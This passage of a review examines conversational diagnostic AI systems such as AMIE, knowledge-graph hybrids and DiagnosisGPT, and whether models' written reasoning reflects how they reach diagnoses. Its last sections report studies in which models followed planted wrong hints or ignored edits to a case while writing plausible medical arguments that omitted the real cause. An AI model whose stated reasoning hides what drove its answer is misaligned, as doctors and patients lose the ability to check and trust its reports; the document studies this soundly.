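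The 2026 version keeps similar notes throughout the consultation and adds a draft management plan. It works through five phases, from the opening complaint to a final chance for the patient to ask questions. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites corrections. A researcher can read all these notes afterwards, but they may not show what actually produced the diagnosis.

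### Where the medical knowledge sits

No single weight in AMIE records a fact about appendicitis, so a doctor can only check what the model has learned about the disease by asking it. The answer shows only what AMIE writes in response to that wording, and AMIE may write something inconsistent with it when a patient describes the symptoms differently in a consultation.

Corrections are uncertain for the same reason. An expert could change MYCIN's advice on tetracycline for young children by editing one rule. The developer of a language model can train it on corrected text or alter some of its weights, then confirm that it answers a direct question correctly. But the correction may fail when a parent mentions the child's age only in passing, and it may also change answers about other drugs, because the same weights contribute to many answers. The developer has to test for both problems and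 can't try every possible wording.

Another option is to give the model the relevant document to read, without changing its weights. Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, with a version of AMIE that manages illnesses over several visits. It retrieves clinical guidelines and cites them in its plans. The paper's supplement includes a sample plan for a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a hormone-producing tumour that can raise blood pressure. Ten of the plan's 14 items cite a guideline, which a doctor can check, and the other four have no citation. According to the supplement, the plan also lacks genetic testing, which could be appropriate. Citations don't help a reader notice a missing item like this.

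### Why results might matter more than explanations

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because experience and trials show that they help. But a convincing explanation can lead doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

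Supporters of end-to-end models conclude that a diagnostic system should earn trust the way a drug does, through careful testing for a specific use. They add that doctors can't always say what made them suspect a disease either. If a readable system misses more diagnoses than an opaque one, choosing it for its readability harms patients.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the hoped-for trust, transparency and protection against bias when a doctor is making a decision about an individual patient. They recommend instead testing models rigorously on data from the developers' own institution and from elsewhere.

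An explanation of a program's output can falsely reassure a doctor. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a program that marks the part of a scan that mattered most to its output. A doctor who sees a kidney in the marked area may assume that the program recognised the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same pixels. To avoid misleading explanations, Rudin recommends a readable model, while Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the black box more thoroughly.

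Cinà and colleagues think the criticism applies less to data whose individual entries have a clear meaning. If a program singles out a patient's blood sugar and weight, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible grounds for its prediction. Symptoms in a consultation are more like these entries than like the pixels of an image. But the clinician's judgement helps only if the explanation reflects how the program actually made its prediction.

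### AMIE and 20 physicians

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians from Canada and India in 159 scenarios, with trained actors as the patients. For each scenario, the actor consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physicians then ranked three to ten possible diagnoses. Three specialists rated each case without knowing who had conducted the consultation.

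AMIE's top-k accuracy was higher than the physicians' for every k from 1 to 10. It had an advantage on the longer lists because the physicians named only 5.36 diagnoses on average, but it was also more accurate on the first diagnosis. The specialists rated it better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the physicians made things up, or in whether they appropriately referred patients for further care.

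To find out where the advantage came from, the team also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, and it diagnosed about as well from those as from its own. AMIE therefore seems to have been better than the physicians at interpreting information, but no better at drawing it out. Interpretation is also the part of the task where Rudin's argument for a readable calculation applies. The trial didn't include a system that used one, so it doesn't show that AMIE's opaque design was responsible for the advantage.

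The test conditions favored AMIE. Physicians rarely interview patients by live text chat, and they had only two pilot sessions to get used to it. AMIE wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more caring. Only ten scenarios involved patients with no new worrying diagnosis, although much of primary care consists of ruling diseases out. In separate tests with software playing the patients, AMIE diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English.

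### One hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with a non-emergency complaint chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk of harm.

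The supervisors did not stop any of the conversations. They interjected three times, to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

A hundred conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If each conversation had a probability $p$ of needing a stop, the chance of seeing no stops would be $(1-p)^{100}$. With $p = 0.03$ that is about 5 per cent, so the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent even among patients like these.

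For the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, three internists read the medical records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. The results count near matches as well as exact ones:

| Position on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| Top three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| Anywhere (top seven) | 88 of 98 | 90% |

A scan, laboratory result or other test confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients. For the other 52, the final diagnosis relied on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence on the clinician. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in this second group, though not significantly so, and a higher share of mild, familiar illnesses could also explain the difference.

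Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans against those of the patients' doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think this is because AMIE, unlike the doctors, could not examine patients or see their records, so it had to consider more diseases and suggest more investigations. Most of the doctors who returned a survey had also read AMIE's interview, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working without it. The lack of a significant difference among 98 patients also does not prove that the two were equally good.

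Every participant in the single-arm study used AMIE, and no comparison group had an ordinary appointment. Doctors who had read AMIE's material called it helpful for preparing for the visit in 75 per cent of their 44 surveys. But the study can't show whether it helped them diagnose more accurately, work faster or order fewer unnecessary tests. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say in Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that the study supports no quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow.

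Real patients also tended to rate their conversations with AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies. They generally liked the conversations, but fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Real patients may therefore be less satisfied than simulated trials suggest.

### Fluent interviews with gaps

Most people who describe their symptoms to a language model use a general one, not a specially designed system like AMIE. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 people who had been in intensive care. Each model asked one question at a time, up to a limit, and then wrote a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Another AI program counted specific failures in each consultation.

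The models were good at phrasing questions, scoring between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5. They were much worse at covering the patient's history, where the best score was 3.02. These are the results for three families of models:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Omitted past medical history | Failed to deal with an uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 87% | 98% |
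| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 51% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61% | 67% | 99% |

The newer models in each family diagnosed considerably better than the oldest, but they didn't reliably take better histories. OpenAI's models became more accurate while omitting the past medical history more often. The small symptom checkers of 2018 also combined correct diagnoses with poor questions.

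Incomplete histories don't account for all the wrong diagnoses. When Niu and colleagues limited their analysis to 190 cases in which the conversation had produced enough information, diagnostic reasoning scores rose by at most 0.28 points out of 5.

These figures are better evidence of the models' weak points than of their likely accuracy in a clinic. Intensive care patients have more complicated illnesses than most people who see a family doctor, so the 62 per cent isn't comparable with AMIE's 56 per cent in Boston. A model that can ask only a limited number of questions may also reasonably use them on the current illness. The automated scoring is a further weakness, although five medical experts reviewed 120 of the consultations and broadly agreed with it. The failure to follow up uncertain answers is harder to excuse, because it occurred in about 90 per cent or more of every model's consultations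 and real patients are often unsure.

### What validation leaves untested

The main objection to relying on tests is that a test covers only the patients and software it included. The Boston study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. No participant had to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would send the right people there.

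The models also change. After 50 conversations in Boston, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the published results combine conversations from both models. Niu and colleagues could not run Claude 4.0 Sonnet on their additional patient groups because it was no longer available. A hospital that waits for a large trial may find that the trial tested a different model from the one it wants to use.

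Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace validation, but object to having to choose between the two. Trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date quickly. Explanations could help developers reject a medically implausible model before a trial, and help clinicians notice failures after one. Cinà and colleagues also dispute the comparison with drugs. They see not knowing why a drug works as a gap in knowledge that medicine should try to close, and they point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator needs to understand and control.

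A well-known model for predicting death from pneumonia shows how testing can miss a problem. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was correct in the hospital's data, because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, people with asthma might have died. More testing on similar records wouldn't have revealed the danger, since those records would also have reflected the extra treatment. Supporters of validation reply that the hospital should have tested the model for the decision it wanted to make. They are right, but someone has to suspect the problem first, and a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had good reason to suspect it.

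Validation also gives only an overall rate. A doctor may know that AMIE's top three diagnoses include the right one 75 per cent of the time, but not whether they include it for her patient. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether AMIE's notes, which gave a probability for each suspected disease at each turn, could help identify the wrong lists. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its final list was correct, and it didn't predict accuracy, so doctors couldn't have used it to decide which lists to distrust. The researchers infer that showing doctors the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses, but they didn't test this, because the doctors in the study never saw the notes.

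## The case for combining a language model with a graph

Systems like KR-DS struggle with vague complaints, and doctors can't directly correct what an end-to-end model has learned. Supporters of hybrid systems hope to avoid both problems by having a language model handle the conversation while a graph supplies medical facts that a doctor can look up. If they are right, designers largely won't have to choose between accuracy and explanation, because the graph's facts will make the system both more accurate and easier to check.

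The case for combining a language model with a graph holds only if the graph improves the diagnoses, or at least does not make them worse. The graph also has to determine the parts of the decision that a doctor would want to check.

### How the graph enters the conversation

Won and colleagues drew their graph from a Korean textbook that contains 48 diagnostic schemas. A schema is a decision tree for a complaint such as a cough or abdominal pain, with the diseases to consider and the features that separate them. The textbook describes each disease separately, so it is hard to find all the diseases that share a symptom. In the graph, two diseases that cause nausea link to the same nausea node, so a program can find one from the other.

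To propose its hypotheses, the system uses Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to turn the conversation into a row of numbers, $h$. The classifier calculates the disease probabilities from these:

$$P(\text{diseases} \mid \text{conversation}) = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a patient can have two diseases at once. The training data included conversations cut off partway, so that the classifier would also work early in a consultation.

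The system follows three links from its two leading diseases. The first brings in their symptoms, causes and risk factors, which is enough to confirm either disease but not to identify a third that fits better. The other two bring in competing diseases and the features that may tell them apart. The system keeps only competing diseases with a probability above 0.005.

These settings matter because the next model is instructed to choose its diagnoses from this piece of the graph. By the end of the conversation, the piece contained 55.9 per cent of the patients' true diseases. When Won and colleagues started from four diseases and used a stricter cut-off, the figure was 42.3 per cent. Even with the better settings, the correct disease was often missing before the final choice. In such a case, a doctor who inspected the piece could find only accurate statements about the wrong diseases, and the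 cause of the omission would be in the classifier.

The second model, which reads this extract as text, is another copy of Qwen, tuned on the practice consultations. It is instructed to ask about the one symptom that best separates the remaining diseases, and to diagnose once the findings clearly match a disease or more questions are unlikely to change the conclusion. No formula determines whether it asks or diagnoses. In one published example, the model identifies heart failure as a possible diagnosis and cites the graph's links from heart failure to breathlessness and swelling, which a doctor can confirm. It then stops asking questions, giving the reason that "the dialogue has reached a sufficient length", which is not a medical reason and which no link in the graph could support.

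The second model does more than repeat the classifier's first choice. At the end of the conversation, that choice was correct 14.2 per cent of the time, while the final diagnosis was correct 25.0 per cent.

### What the graph added

Won and colleagues measured the graph's contribution by running OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the same 275 simulated patients with and without the graph. The version with a graph but no classifier enters it at the nodes closest in meaning to the patient's words.

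| Set-up | Top-1 accuracy | Top-4 accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14.2% | 21.8% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with graph | 21.8% | 34.3% | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with graph and classifier | 24.3% | 38.3% | 14.1 |
| Tuned 7B model with graph and classifier | 25.0% | 41.8% | 6.9 |

The graph raised top-1 accuracy by about half, but it also doubled the length of the conversation, and some of the gain may come from the extra answers. A longer conversation does not ensure high accuracy, since Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 37 turns with the same graph and classifier and reached only 18.7 per cent. The scoring may also have favoured the graph, because it requires exact disease names, which a model can copy from the graph but has to guess when it works from memory. The classifier added a further 2.5 points, partly because it was trained on patients from the same hospital records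 as the test.

The last row of the table suggests that a small, cheap system can compete with a much larger one. Training raised the 7B model's accuracy on the first diagnosis from 17.3 to 25.0 per cent and cut its conversations from 12.4 turns to 6.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, did slightly better on the first diagnosis (26.7 per cent) but worse on the top four (34.5 per cent). However, the comparison includes no tuned model without a graph, so it doesn't show how well the training would have worked on its own.

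All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model may already have learned much of the information the graph supplied. The best system also missed more than half of the true diseases, even with four suggestions, though the test was deliberately hard. The simulated patients had instructions to avoid exact locations, times and descriptions of pain, and to use phrases like "around here" instead. Three physicians compared these replies with those of an existing simulator, and judged the vaguer replies more realistic in 46 per cent of cases and the existing simulator's more realistic in 24 per cent.

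Vague or inaccurate descriptions accounted for 40 of the 162 cases in which the system found no true disease. One patient with appendicitis placed the pain in the upper part of the stomach, and the system suggested gallbladder disease. The textbook's account of appendicitis was correct but didn't match what the patient said. Another patient with a urinary tract infection reported only a fall, confusion and tiredness, as is common in old age. The system suggested a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, or Parkinson's disease. A developer could check whether the graph links confusion to urinary infections and add the link if it is missing.

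Physicians had mixed opinions of the system. Four played patients in 20 sessions and gave it 4.25 out of 5 for resembling real history-taking, but 3.5 for asking necessary questions. Two physicians who read complete conversations found that it missed warning signs and sometimes settled on a diagnosis too quickly, but they considered it useful for forming a first impression.

### Diseases that the graph does not contain

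The 275 test patients all had diseases in the graph. The other 26 per cent of diagnosable patients had diseases outside it, so the original system could not diagnose any of them correctly. For each of 98 such patients, Won and colleagues identified the most similar disease in the graph, such as pulmonary embolism for a patient with deep vein thrombosis. The classifier ranked that disease in its top four in only 13 per cent of cases.

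They tried two remedies. The first was to add an "Other" label, so that the system could indicate that none of its diseases fitted. The second was to add 190 diseases to the graph and retrain the system. In this table, the last column combines both groups of patients in their real proportions and counts only lists that name the true disease:

| System | Top-1, disease in original graph | Top-4, disease in original graph | Top-4, disease outside it | Disease named in top 4, all patients |
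|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 41.8% | 0% | 30.8% |
| With "Other" label | 12.2% | 31.3% | 89.8% (flagged, not named) | 23.1% |
| With 190 added diseases | 20.0% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 35.7% |

The "Other" label flagged most of the patients it was meant for, and it was the system's first answer for 72.4 per cent of them. But it halved top-1 accuracy for all other patients. The 89.8 per cent figure also does not count false alarms, so a system that put "Other" on every list would score 100 per cent. The label is still useful to a doctor if it appears mainly when the patient's disease is not in the graph, because the doctor would otherwise get a list of wrong diseases with no warning.

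Adding the diseases reduced accuracy less but recovered under a fifth of the missing patients. A first attempt, in which a language model gathered the new diseases' symptoms, recovered about a tenth. The result improved when Won and colleagues rebuilt the entries from patient records and retrained the second model on more realistic extracts. By then the classifier placed the right new disease in its top four about half the time, so most of the remaining failures happened later. Conversation may not be enough to diagnose many of these diseases, since some, such as ulcerative colitis, require a test like a colonoscopy.

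An end-to-end model has no fixed list of diseases, so it can name any disease it learned about in training. But this also means its developers can't consult a list to see which diseases it covers.

### Showing the candidates and the confidence

A hybrid can also use written descriptions of diseases instead of a graph. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, wanted to stop language models from diagnosing too soon. In their tests on Muzhi and Dxy, the two small data sets used for KR-DS, GPT-4 asked less than one question per patient on average. They built DiagnosisGPT, which goes through five steps at each turn:

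1. It summarises the patient's symptoms.
2. A search program finds the most similar diseases in a database of 9,604, drawn from medical encyclopaedias, and adds their descriptions.
3. The language model writes an analysis of how well each candidate fits.
4. It gives each candidate a confidence score, with all the scores adding up to 1.
5. If the highest score is above a threshold, it diagnoses that disease. Otherwise it asks about another symptom.

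In one example the leading disease has a score of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the model asks a question. The patient's answer raises the score and the model gives its diagnosis.

A clinic could set the threshold to suit its needs. Chen and colleagues tested different thresholds on 1,148 cases from real doctor-patient dialogues, with three candidate diseases per case. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the average number of questions the model asked from 0.7 to 3.1, and its accuracy from 61.3 to 64.5 per cent. When the model had to choose from all 9,604 diseases, its best accuracy was 44.2 per cent. A version trained to make its decisions without confidence scores asked fewer questions and was less accurate.

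This design lets a doctor check which diseases the model considered, what information the encyclopaedia gives about them and why the questioning stopped. The scores remain opaque because the language model writes "0.45" the same way it writes any other text, so a doctor has no calculation to redo. The choice of question is also less transparent than it appears. Chen and colleagues chose the questions in the training conversations by calculating how much each would reduce the uncertainty in the scores, but the finished model writes its questions without doing this calculation.

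A score can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it. When DiagnosisGPT received all of a patient's symptoms at once, the diagnoses it scored above 0.55 were right more than 90 per cent of the time. That makes its score more useful than AMIE's confidence in the Boston study, which did not predict whether its list was correct. But the result applies only to cases that passed the threshold, and a real patient doesn't supply every symptom at the start.

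Won and colleagues tried the same method on their vaguer patients, using a 7B model and facts from their own graph. The model stopped after two turns on average and was right 10.6 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly lengthened the conversations, which suggests the model was giving high scores on very little evidence. The original DiagnosisGPT is larger and specially trained, so it might have done better.

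### Letting the graph choose the questions

The system in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* leaves less to the language model. GPT-5.5 picks out the symptoms in the patient's message, and an ordinary program matches them to a graph and retrieves up to eight possible diagnoses. The program gives all of them equal weight and looks for the question with the highest information gain:

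$$\text{gain} = H - \sum_{a} P(a)\,H_a$$

$H$ is the current uncertainty in bits, $P(a)$ is the probability of the answer $a$ (yes or no), and $H_a$ is the uncertainty that would remain after that answer. Eight equally likely diagnoses amount to 3 bits. If four of them are linked to fever, either answer leaves four diagnoses, or 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. If only one is linked to a rash, a "yes" would leave one diagnosis, but a "no" is seven times as likely and would leave seven. The expected gain from asking about a rash is 0.54 bits, so the program asks about fever. The graph branch of KR-DS does not calculate this gain.

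GPT-5.5 puts the chosen question into plain language. After each answer, the program removes the diagnoses that don't fit. It asks at most five questions. A second language model then receives the evidence and writes the final ranking. If only one diagnosis remains, the second model has instructions to confirm it whenever it matches the evidence, so its agreement is not an independent second opinion.

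A doctor can redo every step from the matched symptoms to the remaining diagnoses, but she can't redo GPT-5.5's reading of the patient's message, its choice of up to three extra search terms, or the final ranking when several diagnoses remain.

Because the program's intermediate steps are visible, its weaknesses are easy to find. When a patient denies a symptom, the program removes every diagnosis linked to it, so a truthful answer could rule out appendicitis in a patient who has it without a fever. If the patient confirms the symptom, the program instead removes every diagnosis without a link to it, even if the link is missing by mistake. Missing links must be common, because the graph has 129,815 diagnoses and only 82,813 links to symptoms. At least 47,000 diagnoses therefore have no link to any symptom, and the program can never propose them, just as it can never propose a disease outside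 the graph.

The reported gains are very large. Five language models were tested on 1,034 synthetic cases with about half the symptoms withheld. When they answered directly or after rephrasing the question, they gave the exact diagnosis first in 0.6 to 11.0 per cent of cases. With the graph's questions and evidence, they did so in 57.7 to 71.1 per cent. These were recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the benefit extends beyond the older models that Won and colleagues tested.

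However, much of the difference has little to do with medical reasoning. The models without the graph had to produce the exact name in the records, and a program that answered "viral sinusitis" every time would have scored 29 per cent, higher than any of them. When only the broad category of disease had to be right, they scored 74.7 to 83.8 per cent, against 89.0 to 90.8 per cent with the graph. The models without the graph also couldn't ask questions, so the test shows that having more symptoms helps, but not that a graph chooses questions better than a language model would. The simulated patients answered every question correctly from a complete list of symptoms, which real patients can't do.

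Some developers also show the graph to the user. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that redraws a map of symptoms and possible diagnoses after each answer. The paper reports a large increase in trust, but the ratings came from another language model, not from patients or doctors. Users can follow each link on such a map, but the map doesn't show them whether the medical claim behind the link is true.

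### Checking the reasoning afterwards

A graph can also serve as a reference for checking a language model's reasoning after it has answered. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, designed a tool of this type for developers, who often lack the medical training to judge what a model has written. They had GPT-5-mini answer 530 diagnostic questions from a medical licensing exam and set out its reasoning as chains of symptoms and diseases. The tool matches each item to a node in a large biomedical graph. It then finds the shortest routes from the findings in the question to the correct answer, and a language model discards routes that are irrelevant to the case. By comparing the two sets of chains, the tool identifies three types of error:

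- A missing error is the omission of a finding that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the one the model chose.
- A relation error is a step between two items that no route in the graph connects.
- A branch error is a step from an item that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that can't.

One developer used the tool to look for patterns across many questions and noticed that the model often treated fever as evidence only of infection. He added to its instructions a few worked examples in which similar symptoms had a non-infectious cause, and accuracy rose from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent. A second developer found that the model treated itching too readily as a sign of skin disease, and raised accuracy to 85.5 per cent in the same way. The developers didn't try unrelated examples for comparison, and they measured the improvement on the same questions in which they had found the patterns,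 so the gains may not carry over to new cases.

A developer can use this tool to check individual medical claims in the model's reasoning, but it will count a valid step as an error if the graph lacks the link. It may also accept a poor step, because it allows routes of any length and can follow links between symptoms and diseases in both directions. For example, it could connect fever to a disease that never causes fever, through another disease that does and a symptom that the two diseases share. The tool also needs the correct answer in advance, so it can help developers improve a model but can't warn a doctor during a consultation.

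The tool also can't establish that the model used the reasoning it wrote down. Xiang and colleagues asked for structured chains partly because earlier research had found that free-form explanations may be unfaithful. But the model also writes the structured chains, so they may be unfaithful in the same way.

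## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached the diagnosis

When an end-to-end model suggests appendicitis, the only explanation the doctor can usually read is the chain of thought that the model wrote with its answer. She can't look up a link, as she could in a knowledge graph, and methods for reading a model's internal activity are still research tools. Many developers also mean the chain of thought when they call a medical model interpretable. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 by how heavily they relied on chain of thought as an explanation. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI (40 per cent), the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning matching what the model had computed, compared with 22 per cent of papers across all subjects. They cite the DiagnosisGPT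 paper as one that treats the chain of thought as a source of interpretability.

A model's written reasoning can affect its diagnosis, because the model predicts each word from the text so far. A model that has written "the pain is low on the right side" is more likely to continue with "appendicitis". But that text also includes the patient's own words, and the model may get the diagnosis directly from them. It would then have given the same diagnosis whatever reasoning it wrote. A doctor can't tell from the transcript whether the reasoning affected the diagnosis.

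Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for a faithful chain of reasoning. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasons and not on a hidden one. The chain must be complete, disclosing every critical factor, though not every internal calculation. The steps should also be sound, but Barez and colleagues apply this criterion less strictly because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

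Researchers test for these properties by changing something and running the model again, because they can't observe them by reading the chain. They might delete a finding from the case, alter the reasoning and let the model continue from there, or add a misleading hint. Then they check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions what they did.

### Deleted findings and planted hints

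In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. In a separate experiment, they added a line that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

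| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

About nine in ten of the findings that the models cited could therefore be deleted without changing the answer. Some of these deletions removed very little information, though. In one published example, about a baby with silver hair and repeated infections, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the baby had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections.

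Afolabi and colleagues also note that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. For GPT-5 the rates were 31 and 5 per cent. But GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the average deletion corrected about 2.5 answers and made about 4.6 wrong. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, as one would expect if the findings were of some use.

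The hint experiment gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. The hint reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 91 to 26 per cent, yet GPT-5 wrote a medical argument for each answer and never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it mentioned it. The program that counted mentions searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler mentions. It might also be reasonable for a model to rely on an unexplained "correct answer" in its instructions, but an argument that doesn't mention the hint would still leave out the main reason for the model's choice.

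In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question whose right answer was a different option. The models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases, so the experiment found no hidden influence for their reasoning to disclose. Older models were much easier to mislead. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which similar tricks lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent, while the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

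How much a model discloses also depends on which text the researchers read. Afolabi and colleagues scored two to four sentences of displayed reasoning. Many current models first write a much longer reasoning trace, which companies usually withhold from users. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared these traces with the visible replies. They added one misleading sentence to each of 1,153 questions. The sentence was either an invented clinical claim or a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. For the two open models whose traces they could read, 81 to 98 per cent of traces mentioned the added sentence. Across all three models tested, 7 to 90 per cent of visible replies mentioned it.

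The bare statement most closely matches the hint that Afolabi and colleagues used. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, mentioned the statement in 13 per cent of its replies. In 61 per cent of the replies that did not mention it, the model chose the wrong option. The long traces of open models are evidently much more informative than the short explanations that doctors and patients normally see. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5.4's traces are also more informative than its short explanations, because OpenAI does not release them.

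Afolabi and colleagues also asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate the three commercial models' replies to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

| Average rating out of 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (doctors) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (doctors) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
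| Logical consistency (doctors) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay people) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness between the three models, but the lay people trusted them almost equally. For GPT-5, lay trust was unrelated to the doctors' ratings of accuracy (a correlation of 0.03) but rose with their ratings of logical consistency (0.50). For Gemini, lay trust rose with both. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 30 questions per model and the raters agreed only moderately. They are in line with the worry that people trust a reply because it is coherent. They don't show whether the reasoning was faithful, because neither group could see how the models had reached their answers.

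### Reasoning that misses a change in the case

A model that gives the same answer after a change in the case may have considered the change and rightly decided that it made no difference. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, therefore examined the new reasoning as well as the new answer. (This is not the Xu who led the work on KR-DS.)

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model's new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide again.

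Xu and colleagues made many edits of this kind. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or turned a finding into its negation, so that "reports fever" became "does not report fever". For each of 11 open models they collected 965 results, using questions from four medical test sets. A program checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the edited fact:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
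|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The figure of 72.9 per cent is the study's main result. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them, so the unchanged answers are not a fault in themselves. Xu and colleagues see the problem in the reasoning, which did not reflect the edit. They think a faithful chain should reflect a meaningful change in the patient even if the change does not affect the answer.

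That standard is reasonable for the mountain sickness question, where the model described a condition that the question no longer mentioned. It is less convincing for a fact that doesn't affect the answer. If a patient's age is irrelevant to the choice of drug, a short explanation can omit it and still be accurate. The 72.9 per cent includes both chains that contradict the edited case and chains that only omit a detail, and the study doesn't report the number of each.

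Stronger evidence may come from the 16.6 per cent of cases in which the edit changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the edited fact. The edit changed the answer in 19.5 per cent of all cases, so the reasoning omitted the edited fact in about 85 per cent of those. The clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers and independently agreed that 10 were harmful. In one of these, a change to the patient's demographic details led a model to treat signs of sepsis as non-urgent.

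Counting words is a crude way to tell whether reasoning reflects an edit, since a model could write about "a longer illness" without using the word "chronic". Xu and colleagues repeated the count using another language model to judge the meaning, and the main figure rose slightly, to 74.3 per cent. Individual models ranged from 26 to 96 per cent. Meditron-7B had the lowest figure, but only because its answers so often changed without explanation. A small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had the next lowest, at 51 per cent.

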